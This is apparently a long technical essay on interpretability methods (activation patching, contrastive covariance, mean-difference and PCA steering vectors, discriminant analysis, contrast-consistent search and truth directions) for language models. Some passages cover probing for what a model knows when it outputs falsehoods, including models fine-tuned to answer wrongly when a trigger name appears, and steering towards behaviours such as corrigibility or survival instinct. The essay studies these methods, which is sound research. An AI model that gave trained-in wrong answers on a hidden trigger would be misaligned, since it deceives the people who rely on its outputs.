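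Swapping coordinates can give a network internal values that never occur in normal operation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such an intervention can have exactly the expected effect without revealing how the network works.

The simplest example is a network that copies a number, x. It turns x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third contributes to the output.

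If we run the network on x = 1 but replace the coordinate along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from x = 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. The replacement takes its information from the first value, which the network ignores, and changes the output through the second, which the network doesn't otherwise use. The direction therefore seems to be where the network stores x, even though it doesn't include the third value.

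Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. They used sentences like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to find a direction that made the model behave as if the first two names had swapped places. They searched in an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. Earlier research had found that this layer contributes little to the task.

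Replacing the coordinate along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but replacing the layer's entire activation slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output shrank the reduction to 13.5%. Even with its weights replaced by random numbers, the layer had a direction with a stronger effect.

A direction in the residual stream, the running sum of all layers' outputs, passed these checks. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the preference usually reversed. Without the part that the relevant attention heads cannot read, the direction still reduced the preference by 127.5%.

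In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a correct direction can contain an ignored part too. They also regard the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything, because the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that supplies half of the change matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

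In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also claim that the test would reject the third hidden value in the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right one. When they remove the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, they get 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives 5 again. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output, so the test accepts both the right direction and the wrong one.

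I think the objection has less force against contrastive covariance than against an optimised search. Up to its length, each key direction that the SVD returns is

E[(uᵀq)(k⁺ − k⁻)]

where u is the matching query direction. This is a weighted average of real differences between keys. A direction along which the positive and negative keys never differ can't enter it, whereas an optimiser is free to add such a direction because of its effect. Keys are also a bottleneck, which is where Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening. A token can influence a head's logits only through its key, so no other route bypasses the exchange.

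The protection is incomplete because a key direction can combine a part that the queries use with a part they don't. If two keys differ only in the unused part, exchanging their coordinates along that direction also changes the part that the queries use.

Comparison with random subspaces doesn't answer this objection, because an optimised but misleading direction would also beat random ones easily, having been selected for its effect. The comparison also doesn't show that a subspace carries only the intended feature. If ΔC also contains a nuisance feature, the exchange moves that feature too, and attention may respond to it.

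A successful exchange shows that these coordinates are enough to redirect one head's attention. But experiments in GPT-2 and Claude suggest that redirecting one head often won't change the model's answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues looked for the name-order feature in single heads of GPT-2's most relevant layer, and intervening on any one head never produced the expected answer. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the heads to change Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion of a repeated name. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

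### Other ways to explain a match

Contrastive covariance needs no training, but the researcher has to know which feature to look for. Kamath and colleagues avoid this requirement by using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They split each attention logit into terms for query-key pairs of these features, plus terms for biases and whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

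When researchers asked Haiku whether a banana was a given colour, some attention heads attended to "banana" if the colour was plausible, and others attended to it if the colour was not. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Someone using contrastive pairs to find these heads would first have had to suspect that they existed.

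This method requires an autoencoder for every layer, and the features the autoencoders learn may be incomplete. In one example, the terms they did not capture hid the earlier steps of the computation. The method also explains only one logit at a time, so a researcher still has to check by hand why the head did not attend elsewhere.

Gurnee and colleagues instead trained probes for the line width and the character count, and then showed how the two features interact in query-key space. Training a probe requires labeling each token with the feature's value, which is easy for character counts but harder for most other properties. A probe can also succeed on information that a head never uses, while ΔC at least comes from the head's own queries and keys.

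Simple averages may be enough for binding. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) estimates a direction for each position in a list by averaging queries and keys from a group of heads over 100 prompts with random words, so the effects of individual words average out. It then changes the position encoded in the keys and leaves the query unchanged. The averaging requires position labels but no negative condition.

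*PRISM-Δ* (2026), published a month after Lee and colleagues' paper, uses nearly the same algebra, but its aim is to make a model pay more attention to a highlighted passage. For each head, it subtracts one uncentred cross-covariance from another and applies an SVD, but it compares keys with keys, and values (the vectors that a head copies) with values, across versions of a text. The contrast was strongest in the middle layers for keys and in the late layers for values. How strongly a head responded in its keys was only weakly correlated (0.34) with how strongly it responded in its values. A method that examines only queries and keys would miss the differences in values.

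Unsupervised methods, such as Pan and colleagues' SVD of the weights, need neither labels nor pairs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) goes further and splits the query and key weight matrices into rank-one parts. It also reports that, in one layer, the head that attends most strongly to the previous token gives that token only about 60% of its attention. A contrast designed around this obvious role would not capture the other 40%.

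Lee and colleagues suggest unsupervised decomposition as a natural next step and expect two difficulties. An unsupervised method would have to group directions into features without knowing how many directions each feature has. It could also return several components that all make the head attend to the same token, and the head's attention would not show how those components differ.

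## When does a difference of averages do as well?

A much simpler way to compare two conditions is the mean difference. With N contrast pairs, and h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ for the two activations of pair i, the difference within a pair is dᵢ = h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ, and the mean difference is

d̄ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)/N

Researchers mostly use this vector for steering, which means adding it to a model's activations as the model generates text. Nina Rimsky and colleagues called their 2024 version contrastive activation addition. They write each multiple-choice question twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows some behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer, and average the differences in activations over many questions.

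Representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from similar pairs but uses the first principal component of the differences. Some implementations first centre the differences by subtracting d̄ from each, as in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026). The steering toolkit *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) leaves them uncentred and defines the component as the unit vector w that maximises the sum of (wᵀdᵢ)².

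Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) include another option in their toolkit EasySteer, one that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its activations. This leaves dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, which always average to zero, so the result is the same as uncentred PCA of the differences. The method can therefore find a constant shift, which centring the differences would remove.

### Constant shifts and changing signs

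Suppose the feature contributes v = (3, 0) to the difference in every pair, and a nuisance feature adds 4 to the second coordinate of the difference in half of the pairs and subtracts 4 in the other half. The differences are (3, 4) and (3, −4), and their mean is v. Centring the differences leaves (0, 4) and (0, −4), so the first principal component is the nuisance direction, at a right angle to v.

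Without the nuisance feature, centring the differences would leave nothing. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, use this ideal case to show that the mean difference recovers v, while the first principal component of the differences is undefined.

Uncentred PCA keeps the shift but doesn't necessarily rank it first. The uncentred matrix has 9 and 16 on its diagonal, so the nuisance direction still ranks first. If the nuisance feature added only ±2, the entries would be 9 and 4, and v would rank first. Uncentred PCA therefore ranks the shift first only when it is larger than the nuisance variation in a typical pair, however many pairs are collected.

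The mean has no such threshold because its error shrinks as the number of pairs grows. If the signs of the nuisance feature are random, 100 pairs leave an error of about 4/√100 = 0.4 on the second coordinate, which tilts the mean by about 8 degrees.

Suppose there is no nuisance feature, and half of the differences are +v and half are −v. The mean is zero, but the covariance is vvᵀ, whose leading eigenvector points along v. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the researcher needs some labelled examples to decide which direction is positive.

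Whether it is useful to find a feature that changes in both directions across pairs depends on the goal. Someone looking for an age direction might use pairs in which gender also changes, sometimes from man to woman and sometimes the other way. The mean difference removes gender, while PCA may rank it above age. But if nobody has recorded which member of each pair is positive, the signs of all the features are arbitrary, so the mean difference is no use. Contrast-consistent search is designed for this case and looks for a truth-like direction in unlabelled contrast pairs.

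Most cases lie between these two. For a v of length 1 and no noise:

| Share of pairs with +v | Mean difference | Centred variance along v | Uncentred variance along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | v | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.8v | 0.36 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5v | 0.75 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In each row, the last column equals the centred variance plus the squared length of the mean (for example, 0.36 + 0.64), as the identity for uncentred covariances requires. An uncentred method therefore responds to both constant and changing shifts, but its result alone doesn't show which it found.

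Subtracting the uncentred covariances of two conditions mixes the two signals as well, in proportions that depend on the origin. With μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the means and Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ for the centred covariances,

C⁺ − C⁻ = Σ⁺ − Σ⁻ + μ⁺μ⁺ᵀ − μ⁻μ⁻ᵀ

If the origin is at μ⁻, the last term is zero and the one before it contains the whole shift. If the origin is halfway between the means, then μ⁺ = −μ⁻ and the two terms cancel, so a constant shift has no effect on the result.

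Xenos and colleagues subtract the average of all class means from the activations. With several emotions, a shift in the mean of one of them generally still affects the subspace. With only two classes, that average is the midpoint between their means, so at equal weights the subspace depends only on how the variation within each class differs. Their final vector still depends on the shift, because they project a mean difference onto the subspace to get it.

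### When the query never changes

For an attention head, the contrastive covariance can itself reduce to a mean difference. If the query q is the same in all pairs, it factors out of both averages:

ΔC = E[qk⁺ᵀ] − E[qk⁻ᵀ] = q(k̄⁺ − k̄⁻)ᵀ

Here k̄⁺ and k̄⁻ are the average keys in the two conditions. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of the same vector, so its rank is one (or zero, if the average keys are equal). An SVD adds nothing to the two averages, because the query direction is that of q, the key direction is that of k̄⁺ − k̄⁻, and the singular value is the product of the lengths of these two vectors.

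The same reduction works for the invented head under a slightly weaker condition. The query may vary, as long as the difference between the keys doesn't vary with it. The head's two fruit queries, (2, 11) and (10, 5), average (6, 8), and replacing a vehicle key with the matching fruit key always adds (2, 0). Multiplying (6, 8) by (2, 0) gives the rows (12, 0) and (16, 0), which is the ΔC found from all four queries.

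If we pool the fruit and vehicle requests, the mean key difference is zero, but ΔC is unchanged because the query changes sign whenever the key difference does.

In general, ΔC is the sum of a mean part and a covariance part:

ΔC = q̄(k̄⁺ − k̄⁻)ᵀ + (centred cross-covariance in C⁺ − centred cross-covariance in C⁻)

In the toy retrieval task of Lee and colleagues, the hidden variables average zero, so the mean part is zero and the method relies entirely on the covariance. Their category experiment seems to be the opposite case, because each ΔC used requests for only one category and had rank one. I infer that for fruit, the method found little more than the difference between the average fruit key and the average key of the other items.

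The rank alone doesn't prove this, because a category could occupy one dimension even if the queries varied. The cosine between the leading key direction and the mean key difference would be a direct check, and it should be close to 1 if the inference is right.

Pooling prompts that request different categories would better test what the covariance adds to a difference of averages. With k categories, each requested equally often and with equally many items, the mean key difference is zero, but ΔC can have a rank of up to k − 1. The word-identity contrast already pools requests, since the requested word varies across prompts, and a single difference of averages could not have produced its much higher rank.

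### Which estimator steers best?

Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector, in the sense that it minimises the average squared distance between each negative activation, after adding the vector, and its positive partner. For any steering vector s, this distance splits into two parts:

E‖d − s‖² = E‖d − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − s‖²

Only the second part depends on s, and it is zero when s = d̄. The theorem is therefore the familiar fact that the mean minimises squared error. It holds even when half of the differences are +v and half are −v, in which case the optimal vector is zero and steering does nothing. The theorem doesn't show that the mean isolates a feature or has the largest effect on behaviour.

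Their experiments are better evidence for that. They steered Llama-7B-Chat at layer 13 towards seven behaviours, using a validation set to choose each vector's multiplier between 0.5 and 3. The mean difference gave the best results on multiple-choice questions for all seven. The table shows the average probability of the matching answer for four of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | PCA of differences | Trained classifier |
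|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 85.7% | 64.3% | 79.5% |
| Refusal | 87.5% | 64.5% | 79.2% |
| Self-awareness | 64.9% | 36.2% | 40.3% |
| Survival instinct | 61.7% | 54.5% | 43.1% |

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of direction from the effect of length. Im and Li scaled the principal components to length 1 and multiplied them by at most 3, whereas the mean difference kept its natural length. If that length is much greater than 3, the components were too short for a fair comparison. For refusal, PCA of the differences gave 64.5% when steering towards the behaviour and 63.0% when steering away from it, so steering with it had almost no effect.

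PCA probably found the wrong direction too. When Im and Li plotted the activations for corrigibility, the positive and negative ones differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component. The answer letters may be part of the reason. If the matching answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, the difference between the two letters changes sign across pairs, like the ±4 in the example above. Averaging cancels this difference, but PCA can rank it first. The letters can't be the whole explanation, because PCA also did badly in a second experiment with written-out answers.

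In that experiment, GPT-4 rated free-form replies from 1 to 10 for how well they matched the behaviour. The mean difference had the largest effect for four behaviours and the classifier for the other three. For corrigibility, steering towards the behaviour instead of away from it raised the rating by 7.6 points with the classifier and 2.3 with the mean difference.

On multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already favoured the right answer, the mean difference also lowered that answer's probability for every behaviour, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12 points. Im and Li point out that the mean difference is built to move negative activations to where the positive ones are, and nothing in that objective keeps an activation that is already there from being moved away.

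The results were less one-sided when Xu and colleagues tested both estimators on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from models. On multiple-choice questions, PCA raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 50.6% to 62.7%, while the mean difference raised it to 56.8%. The mean difference did better by half a point to two points on open-ended questions for the same model, and on both kinds of question for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

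Published scores for "RepE" (representation engineering) don't all come from the same method. Xenos and colleagues subtract the mean negative activation from each positive activation, then take the leading singular vector of the result. By the identity for uncentred covariances, this combines the spread of the positive class with the shift between the class means. On Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference scored higher than this method on all four benchmarks, but on emotions only by 78.9 to 78.4 out of 100.

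They also tested principal components of the positive activations alone, centred on their own mean, which involve no contrast. On the same model, these beat the mean difference on two of the four benchmarks. I would therefore not draw strong conclusions from small differences between steering scores.

### Correct and incorrect programs

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the estimators for reading a feature rather than steering with it. From pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task, they computed a direction for correctness in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then used it to pick the correct program out of four candidates. They tried 576 configurations, varying the estimator, the prompt, the tokens, the data and the model.

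The mean difference beat centred PCA on both benchmarks, HumanEval and the harder BigCodeBench. Every other choice in constructing the direction had a different best setting on each. For instance, averaging over all the tokens of a program worked better on BigCodeBench, while using the last token worked better on HumanEval. But with directions fitted on each benchmark's own data, the choice of estimator explained only 14% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench and 3% on HumanEval.

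Centred PCA works here even though it removes any constant shift, possibly because the shift has the same direction in every pair but varies in size. If dᵢ = sᵢv, where the sizes sᵢ vary around a mean of 1, the mean difference is v and the centred covariance is a multiple of vvᵀ, so both methods find the right direction.

The choice of pairs mattered far more. In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues made each incorrect program by adding one small fault to the correct one. This should have isolated correctness better than comparing two independently written programs.

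| Fitted on pairs with one fault | Held-out pairs of the same kind | Choosing among four BigCodeBench candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 83.3% | 19.6% |
| Centred PCA | 81.4% | 20.0% |

Guessing among four candidates gives 25%, and a mean difference fitted on the ordinary failed attempts reached 56.7%. Changing the estimator made a difference of at most two points, while changing the pairs made a difference of 37. (On HumanEval, the closer pairs cost only about five points.)

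Part of the loss in accuracy on BigCodeBench came from choosing the layer on other data. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose it on the benchmark, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 32.9%, which is still poor. The close pairs seem to have defined a narrower feature, something like "contains a small edit that breaks the program", which doesn't help much in judging programs written from scratch.

### Discriminant analysis and probes

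Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also starts from the mean difference, but it multiplies this difference by the inverse of Σ, the centred covariance within each condition:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Suppose a feature shifts the first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, and the noise in the two coordinates has variance 1 and covariance 0.8. The mean difference is (1, 0), but w points along (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees away. Because the noise in the two coordinates is correlated, subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first removes some of the noise and separates the conditions better. If the noise is normally distributed, projecting onto the mean difference classifies 69% of the activations correctly, and projecting onto w classifies 80%.

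So w detects the feature better but identifies its direction less accurately. If we remove the direction (1, 0), only the second coordinate is left, and no classifier can do better than chance. If we remove the direction of w instead, a classifier can still get 59% of the activations right.

A trained probe, such as a logistic regression classifier, learns a similar reweighting. Im and Li show that when training starts from zero, the first step is roughly along the mean difference, and that later steps can move away from it, especially when there are few samples.

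LDA and contrastive covariance use the covariance for nearly opposite purposes. LDA assumes that both conditions have the same centred covariance and gives less weight to directions along which the data vary a lot within each condition. Contrastive covariance uses the differences between the covariances. If LDA's assumption held exactly, subtracting the centred covariances would give zero.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measured the effects of these choices on real activations. They took vectors that the language model BERT had produced from short biographies and estimated a subspace for the person's gender in five ways. They then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the part of each vector inside the subspace, and separately from the part outside it.

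For all five methods, gender could be predicted with about 99% accuracy from inside the subspace. Outside it, accuracy was still 99% for logistic regression and LDA, but only 58 to 59% for the three methods that use class means or covariances with the class label. Always guessing the more common gender would have given 53.5%. A probe's direction can therefore predict gender almost perfectly even though removing it leaves almost all the information about gender.

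The class means sometimes did worse than LDA. In a BERT model that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict people's professions, the subspace from the class means gave only 73.6% accuracy on gender, compared with 95.9% for LDA. Im and Li's theorem does not predict this gap, because it is only about how far the activations move, not how much other variation lies along the same direction.

LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, did well on both measures. On the fine-tuned model, it matched LDA's 95.9% inside the subspace and left 68.5% outside, close to the 66.6% for the class means. This is because, with two classes, LEACE measures the feature along the LDA direction but subtracts it along the mean difference.

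### Choosing an estimator

To check for a constant shift, a researcher can divide the squared length of the mean difference by the average squared length of the individual differences. If the signs of the differences were random, this ratio would be about 1/N for N pairs. In the example with (3, 4) and (3, −4), it is 9/25, or 0.36, far above the 0.01 expected by chance for 100 pairs. The mean can be accurate even when the ratio is well below 1.

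If the shift is clear, the mean difference is usually the best choice. It needs the least data, has a definite sign and doesn't require the feature to dominate the variation. LDA or a probe may be more accurate for detecting the feature in new inputs. Like shuffling and splitting, this test can't distinguish the feature from a leak.

When the sign varies from pair to pair, PCA of the differences can find the feature if the feature varies more than everything else. If a nuisance feature varies more, the researcher needs a background set to subtract, as in contrastive PCA.

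Averages can be enough even for a feature with several dimensions. If the data are labelled with the feature's values, the averages for the separate values span the subspace, as the averages for each character count did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A covariance becomes useful when the labels only separate a condition where the feature varies from one where it doesn't.

Averages per value also work less well when new values keep appearing. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a subspace for speaker identity in the speech model HuBERT from 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. Accuracy at telling the new speakers apart was only 18% with the class means, compared with 49% with LDA and LEACE and 80% with the full activations. Even with 1,172 training speakers, a 40-dimensional LEACE subspace reached only 61%, and reaching 77% took 400 dimensions.

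For a relation between two tokens, the difference between the average keys is enough if the query is for the same thing in every prompt. When the query varies along with the matching key, the average keys can be identical in the two conditions, and only the cross-covariance will show the match.

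## What can pairs show when nobody says which member is positive?

Suppose a researcher has a thousand yes-no questions without answers. Adding "Yes" to one copy of each question and "No" to another gives a thousand pairs, each with one true member. The researcher can't compute a mean difference for truth without knowing which member is true. But if a network represents truth along some direction, the two members of a pair should lie on opposite sides along it, and the researcher can look for that direction without knowing the answers.

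In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) built contrast-consistent search on this idea. They wanted to find what a model represents as true even when it outputs something false.

### Two losses

The members of a pair differ in truth and in their last word, which is "Yes" or "No". The word causes the same shift in every pair, but the shift caused by truth changes sign, because the right answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", which removes the shift caused by the word. This centring would be harmful if the wanted feature were a constant shift, because it would remove that too.

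They then train a probe that turns an activation x into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θᵀx + b)

The function σ squeezes any number into that range, and training adjusts θ and b. With x⁺ for the "Yes" member and x⁻ for the "No" member, whichever is true, the loss for one pair is

[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, is small only if at least one member gets a probability near zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

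The loss is the same if we swap "true" and "false", so minimizing it doesn't determine whether a high probe output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one.

Contrast-consistent search answered 71.2% of questions correctly across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with their outputs balanced between the two answers, gave 67.2%, and a classifier trained on the right answers gave 83.7%. When the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the preceding answers were correct, which weakens this result as evidence of hidden knowledge. The unusual prompt may have confused the model without misleading it.

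### The pairs or the loss?

Burns and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, taking the first principal component of the centred differences x⁺ − x⁻. It reached 70.1%, only about one point less. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, take this as a sign that much of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency loss. In their own experiments, the two methods also gave the same answer more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

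In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed one loss at a time on five datasets where the full method worked well. Average accuracy stayed between 81 and 100% with only the confidence loss, but fell to between 60 and 70% with only the consistency loss.

The confidence loss must do more than rule out the answer of 0.5 for everything, because accuracy stayed low when Schouten and Bloem ruled out that answer in other ways, such as fixing the length of θ. Their explanation is that consistency is trivial along a direction where the activations barely vary. Both projections are then close to zero, so both probabilities are close to 0.5 and add up to about 1, whatever the direction represents. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with high variance, where consistency is harder to achieve by accident. On film reviews, probes trained with this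 loss alone had an average cosine of over 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations.

### What the variance of a difference rewards

The principal component has the same two ingredients. Let A and B be the projections of a pair's two members onto some direction. Then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

PCA of the differences finds the direction that maximises the left-hand side. On the right, the covariance is negative if A tends to be high when B is low, so the last term rewards contrast. The two variances reward a direction simply for varying a lot. Three invented directions show how they can conflict:

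| Direction | Var(A) + Var(B) | −2Cov(A, B) | Var(A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, opposite in the two members | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Topic, identical in the two members | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Noise, independent in the two members | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The topic has high variance, but it cancels because both members of a pair share it. The noise remains, and PCA ranks it above truth even though it contains no contrast.

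The research group EleutherAI used this identity to argue that the principal component is better motivated than it first appears, since it already rewards a statement and its negation for having opposite scores. In *VINC-S* (2024), the group gave each part its own weight and added two more:

- α multiplies the variances, Cov(X⁺) + Cov(X⁻).
- γ multiplies the contrast, −Cov(X⁺, X⁻) − Cov(X⁻, X⁺).
- β penalises differences between paraphrases of the same statement.
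- σ (here a weight, not the squeezing function) rewards separation between the average true and the average false statement, if some labels are available.

The solution is the leading eigenvector of the weighted sum of matrices. Weighting variance and contrast equally, with all other weights set to zero, gives PCA of the differences. Using only the last term gives the mean difference. In the table, the truth direction scores higher than the noise direction once γ is more than twice α.

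EleutherAI tested the method on the Quirky Models benchmark, whose models are fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" does. The group fitted probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder ones with Bob. They measured the probability that a probe scores a true statement higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over all layers, this probability was 0.648 for the best weightings, 0.63 for the mean difference and 0.611 for PCA of the differences.

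Those best weightings all included variance and gave no weight to contrast, because including contrast made the probes worse. EleutherAI had expected variance to be the useless term. The effects were small, though, and almost any weighting that included variance did well at the layer selected by a standard rule of thumb. The group calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

### Sums and differences of pairs

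Schouten and Bloem go the other way and remove the variances completely. They put the centred activations into two matrices, X⁺ and X⁻, with one row per pair, and call both sets stacked together X. The sum C = X⁺ + X⁻ retains what the members have in common, and the difference D = X⁺ − X⁻ retains what distinguishes them. A contrastive direction should have little variance in C and a lot in D, compared with its variance in X. Subtracting gives

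CᵀC − XᵀX = X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺

DᵀD − XᵀX = −(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺)

The variance terms for the separate members cancel, leaving only their cross-covariance. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors in opposite order, so we can start from either the sums or the differences. For the three directions in the table, the second matrix gives the values in the −2Cov column, where truth ranks first.

This matrix is a contrastive covariance, with the differences as the positive condition and the single activations as the negative one. Up to sign and scale, it is also the matrix that Wu, Sun and Yang's PCA+ uses to find what matched pairs share. One end of its spectrum contains the features on which the members of a pair agree, and the other end contains those on which they disagree.

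Dividing instead of subtracting leads to the same place. The ratio of the variance in D to that in X is

1 − 2Cov(A, B)/(Var(A) + Var(B))

It is 0 when the members are identical, 1 when they are unrelated, and 2 when they are exact opposites. Replacing D with C changes the minus to a plus and reverses the order.

The difference form still somewhat favors high-variance directions, because covariance depends on scale. If A and B each have a variance of 100 along some direction and a correlation of only −0.05, then −2Cov is 10, which is more than the perfect contrast in the table gets. The ratio form gives that direction 1.05 and the truth direction 2. In Schouten and Bloem's experiments, however, the two forms performed about equally well.

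They had hoped to get two directions from this, one for telling true statements from false ones and another for moving an activation from false to true. These directions differ when truth is correlated with other features, as LDA and the mean difference do. This failed because sums and differences give the same eigenvectors. It may still be possible to find the direction of displacement by multiplying the ratio form's leading direction by the covariance of X, at least in the ideal case where the members of each pair are displaced along one line and everything else is shared and uncorrelated with truth.

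### Nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They took activations either at the answer itself or at the full stop after it, and trained contrast-consistent search from 30 random starting points. At the full stop, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Contrast-consistent search, worst to best run | First principal component of D | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
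| comparisons | 92–92% | 56% | 93% |
| sp_en_trans (translations) | 99–99% | 99% | 99% |
| cities | 98–99% | 51% | 99% |
| amazon (product reviews) | 92–93% | 53% | 93% |
| imdb (film reviews) | 87–89% | 87% | 89% |
| ent_bank | 48–94% | 86% | 89% |
| snli | 81–93% | 81% | 87% |
| copa | 47–52% | 49% | 48% |
| rte | 45–68% | 58% | 58% |

On "cities", which contains statements like "The city of Bhopal is in India", the first principal component was no better than guessing, while the difference form was almost perfect. On "amazon", the first principal component scored 53% and the difference form scored 93%. PCA still found the truth direction, but in a later component. The second component scored 97% on "cities" and 92% on "amazon", and the fourth scored 94% on "comparisons". The members of the pairs differed more along some direction other than truth, as they do along the noise direction in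 the invented example.

At the answer token, the principal component did not have this problem, and it matched the difference form to within a point on seven of the nine datasets. The benefit of removing the variances therefore depends on where the activations come from. The main advantage over contrast-consistent search is that an eigenproblem has a definite solution, whereas the search's results on "ent_bank" ranged from 48 to 94% depending on its random start.

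These results contradict EleutherAI's less directly than they seem to. Schouten and Bloem fitted and tested each probe on the same kind of question at one layer. EleutherAI tested whether a probe still worked when the model had been trained to give wrong answers, and averaged its results over all layers, including those where truth may be hard to find by any method.

Every method failed on "copa" and "rte". An accuracy near 50% could mean either that the model doesn't represent the answer or that the pairs don't isolate it.

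### When the pairs contrast something else

COPA is a test of common sense. A prompt describes an event, such as a host serving dinner to his guests, and gives two possible effects, such as the guests being gracious or going hungry. Other prompts give two possible causes instead. After a question about which is more likely, the prompt ends in "choice 1" or "choice 2".

The two members of a pair differ by a single digit, but the digit refers to an event, so everything about that event changes with it. When Schouten and Bloem looked at the answers with the strongest projections onto the first eigenvector, they found that it seemed to encode sentiment. The guests who went hungry scored 3.2 and the gracious ones −2.3. A scientist who fabricated her data scored 3.9, and one who validated her theory −2.9. Where neither outcome was particularly good or bad, as when someone pressed the gas pedal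 and either the car accelerated or its door opened, both scores were close to zero.

The interpretation comes from reading examples, so it is less certain than a measured accuracy. But it explains well why the first eigenvector predicted the right answer only 53% of the time, since whether an event is pleasant has little to do with whether it is the more likely one.

The second eigenvector predicted the answer 70% of the time, slightly more often than the best of the 30 runs of contrast-consistent search (68%). So the model did represent the answer, but the members of the pairs differed more strongly in something else.

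The eigenvalues for COPA had been a warning sign. When pairs isolate one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the others, as it was for "amazon". For COPA, the spectrum was flatter, and two eigenvalues stood out. In general, Schouten and Bloem found flatter spectra on the datasets where the accuracy of contrast-consistent search varied most between runs. But a flat spectrum doesn't mean that the first direction is wrong. The spectrum for "snli" was even flatter, and the difference form scored 82% there.

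The improvement on COPA came from looking at more than one direction, not from subtracting the variances. The second principal component of the ordinary differences scored 71%, but identifying it as the direction for truth required labels.

### Four statements about each city

A researcher can also build several contrasts into the data on purpose. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, wanted to know why classifiers trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. They modelled the activation for a statement as

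a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for its dataset, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p, the polarity, is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. A classifier that sees only affirmative statements can't tell the two apart, so it learns a mixture that breaks down when the word "not" appears. Bürger and colleagues found both directions in models from several families.

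The values for four statements about one city show what τp means:

| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Bhopal is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Bhopal is not in India | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Bhopal is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

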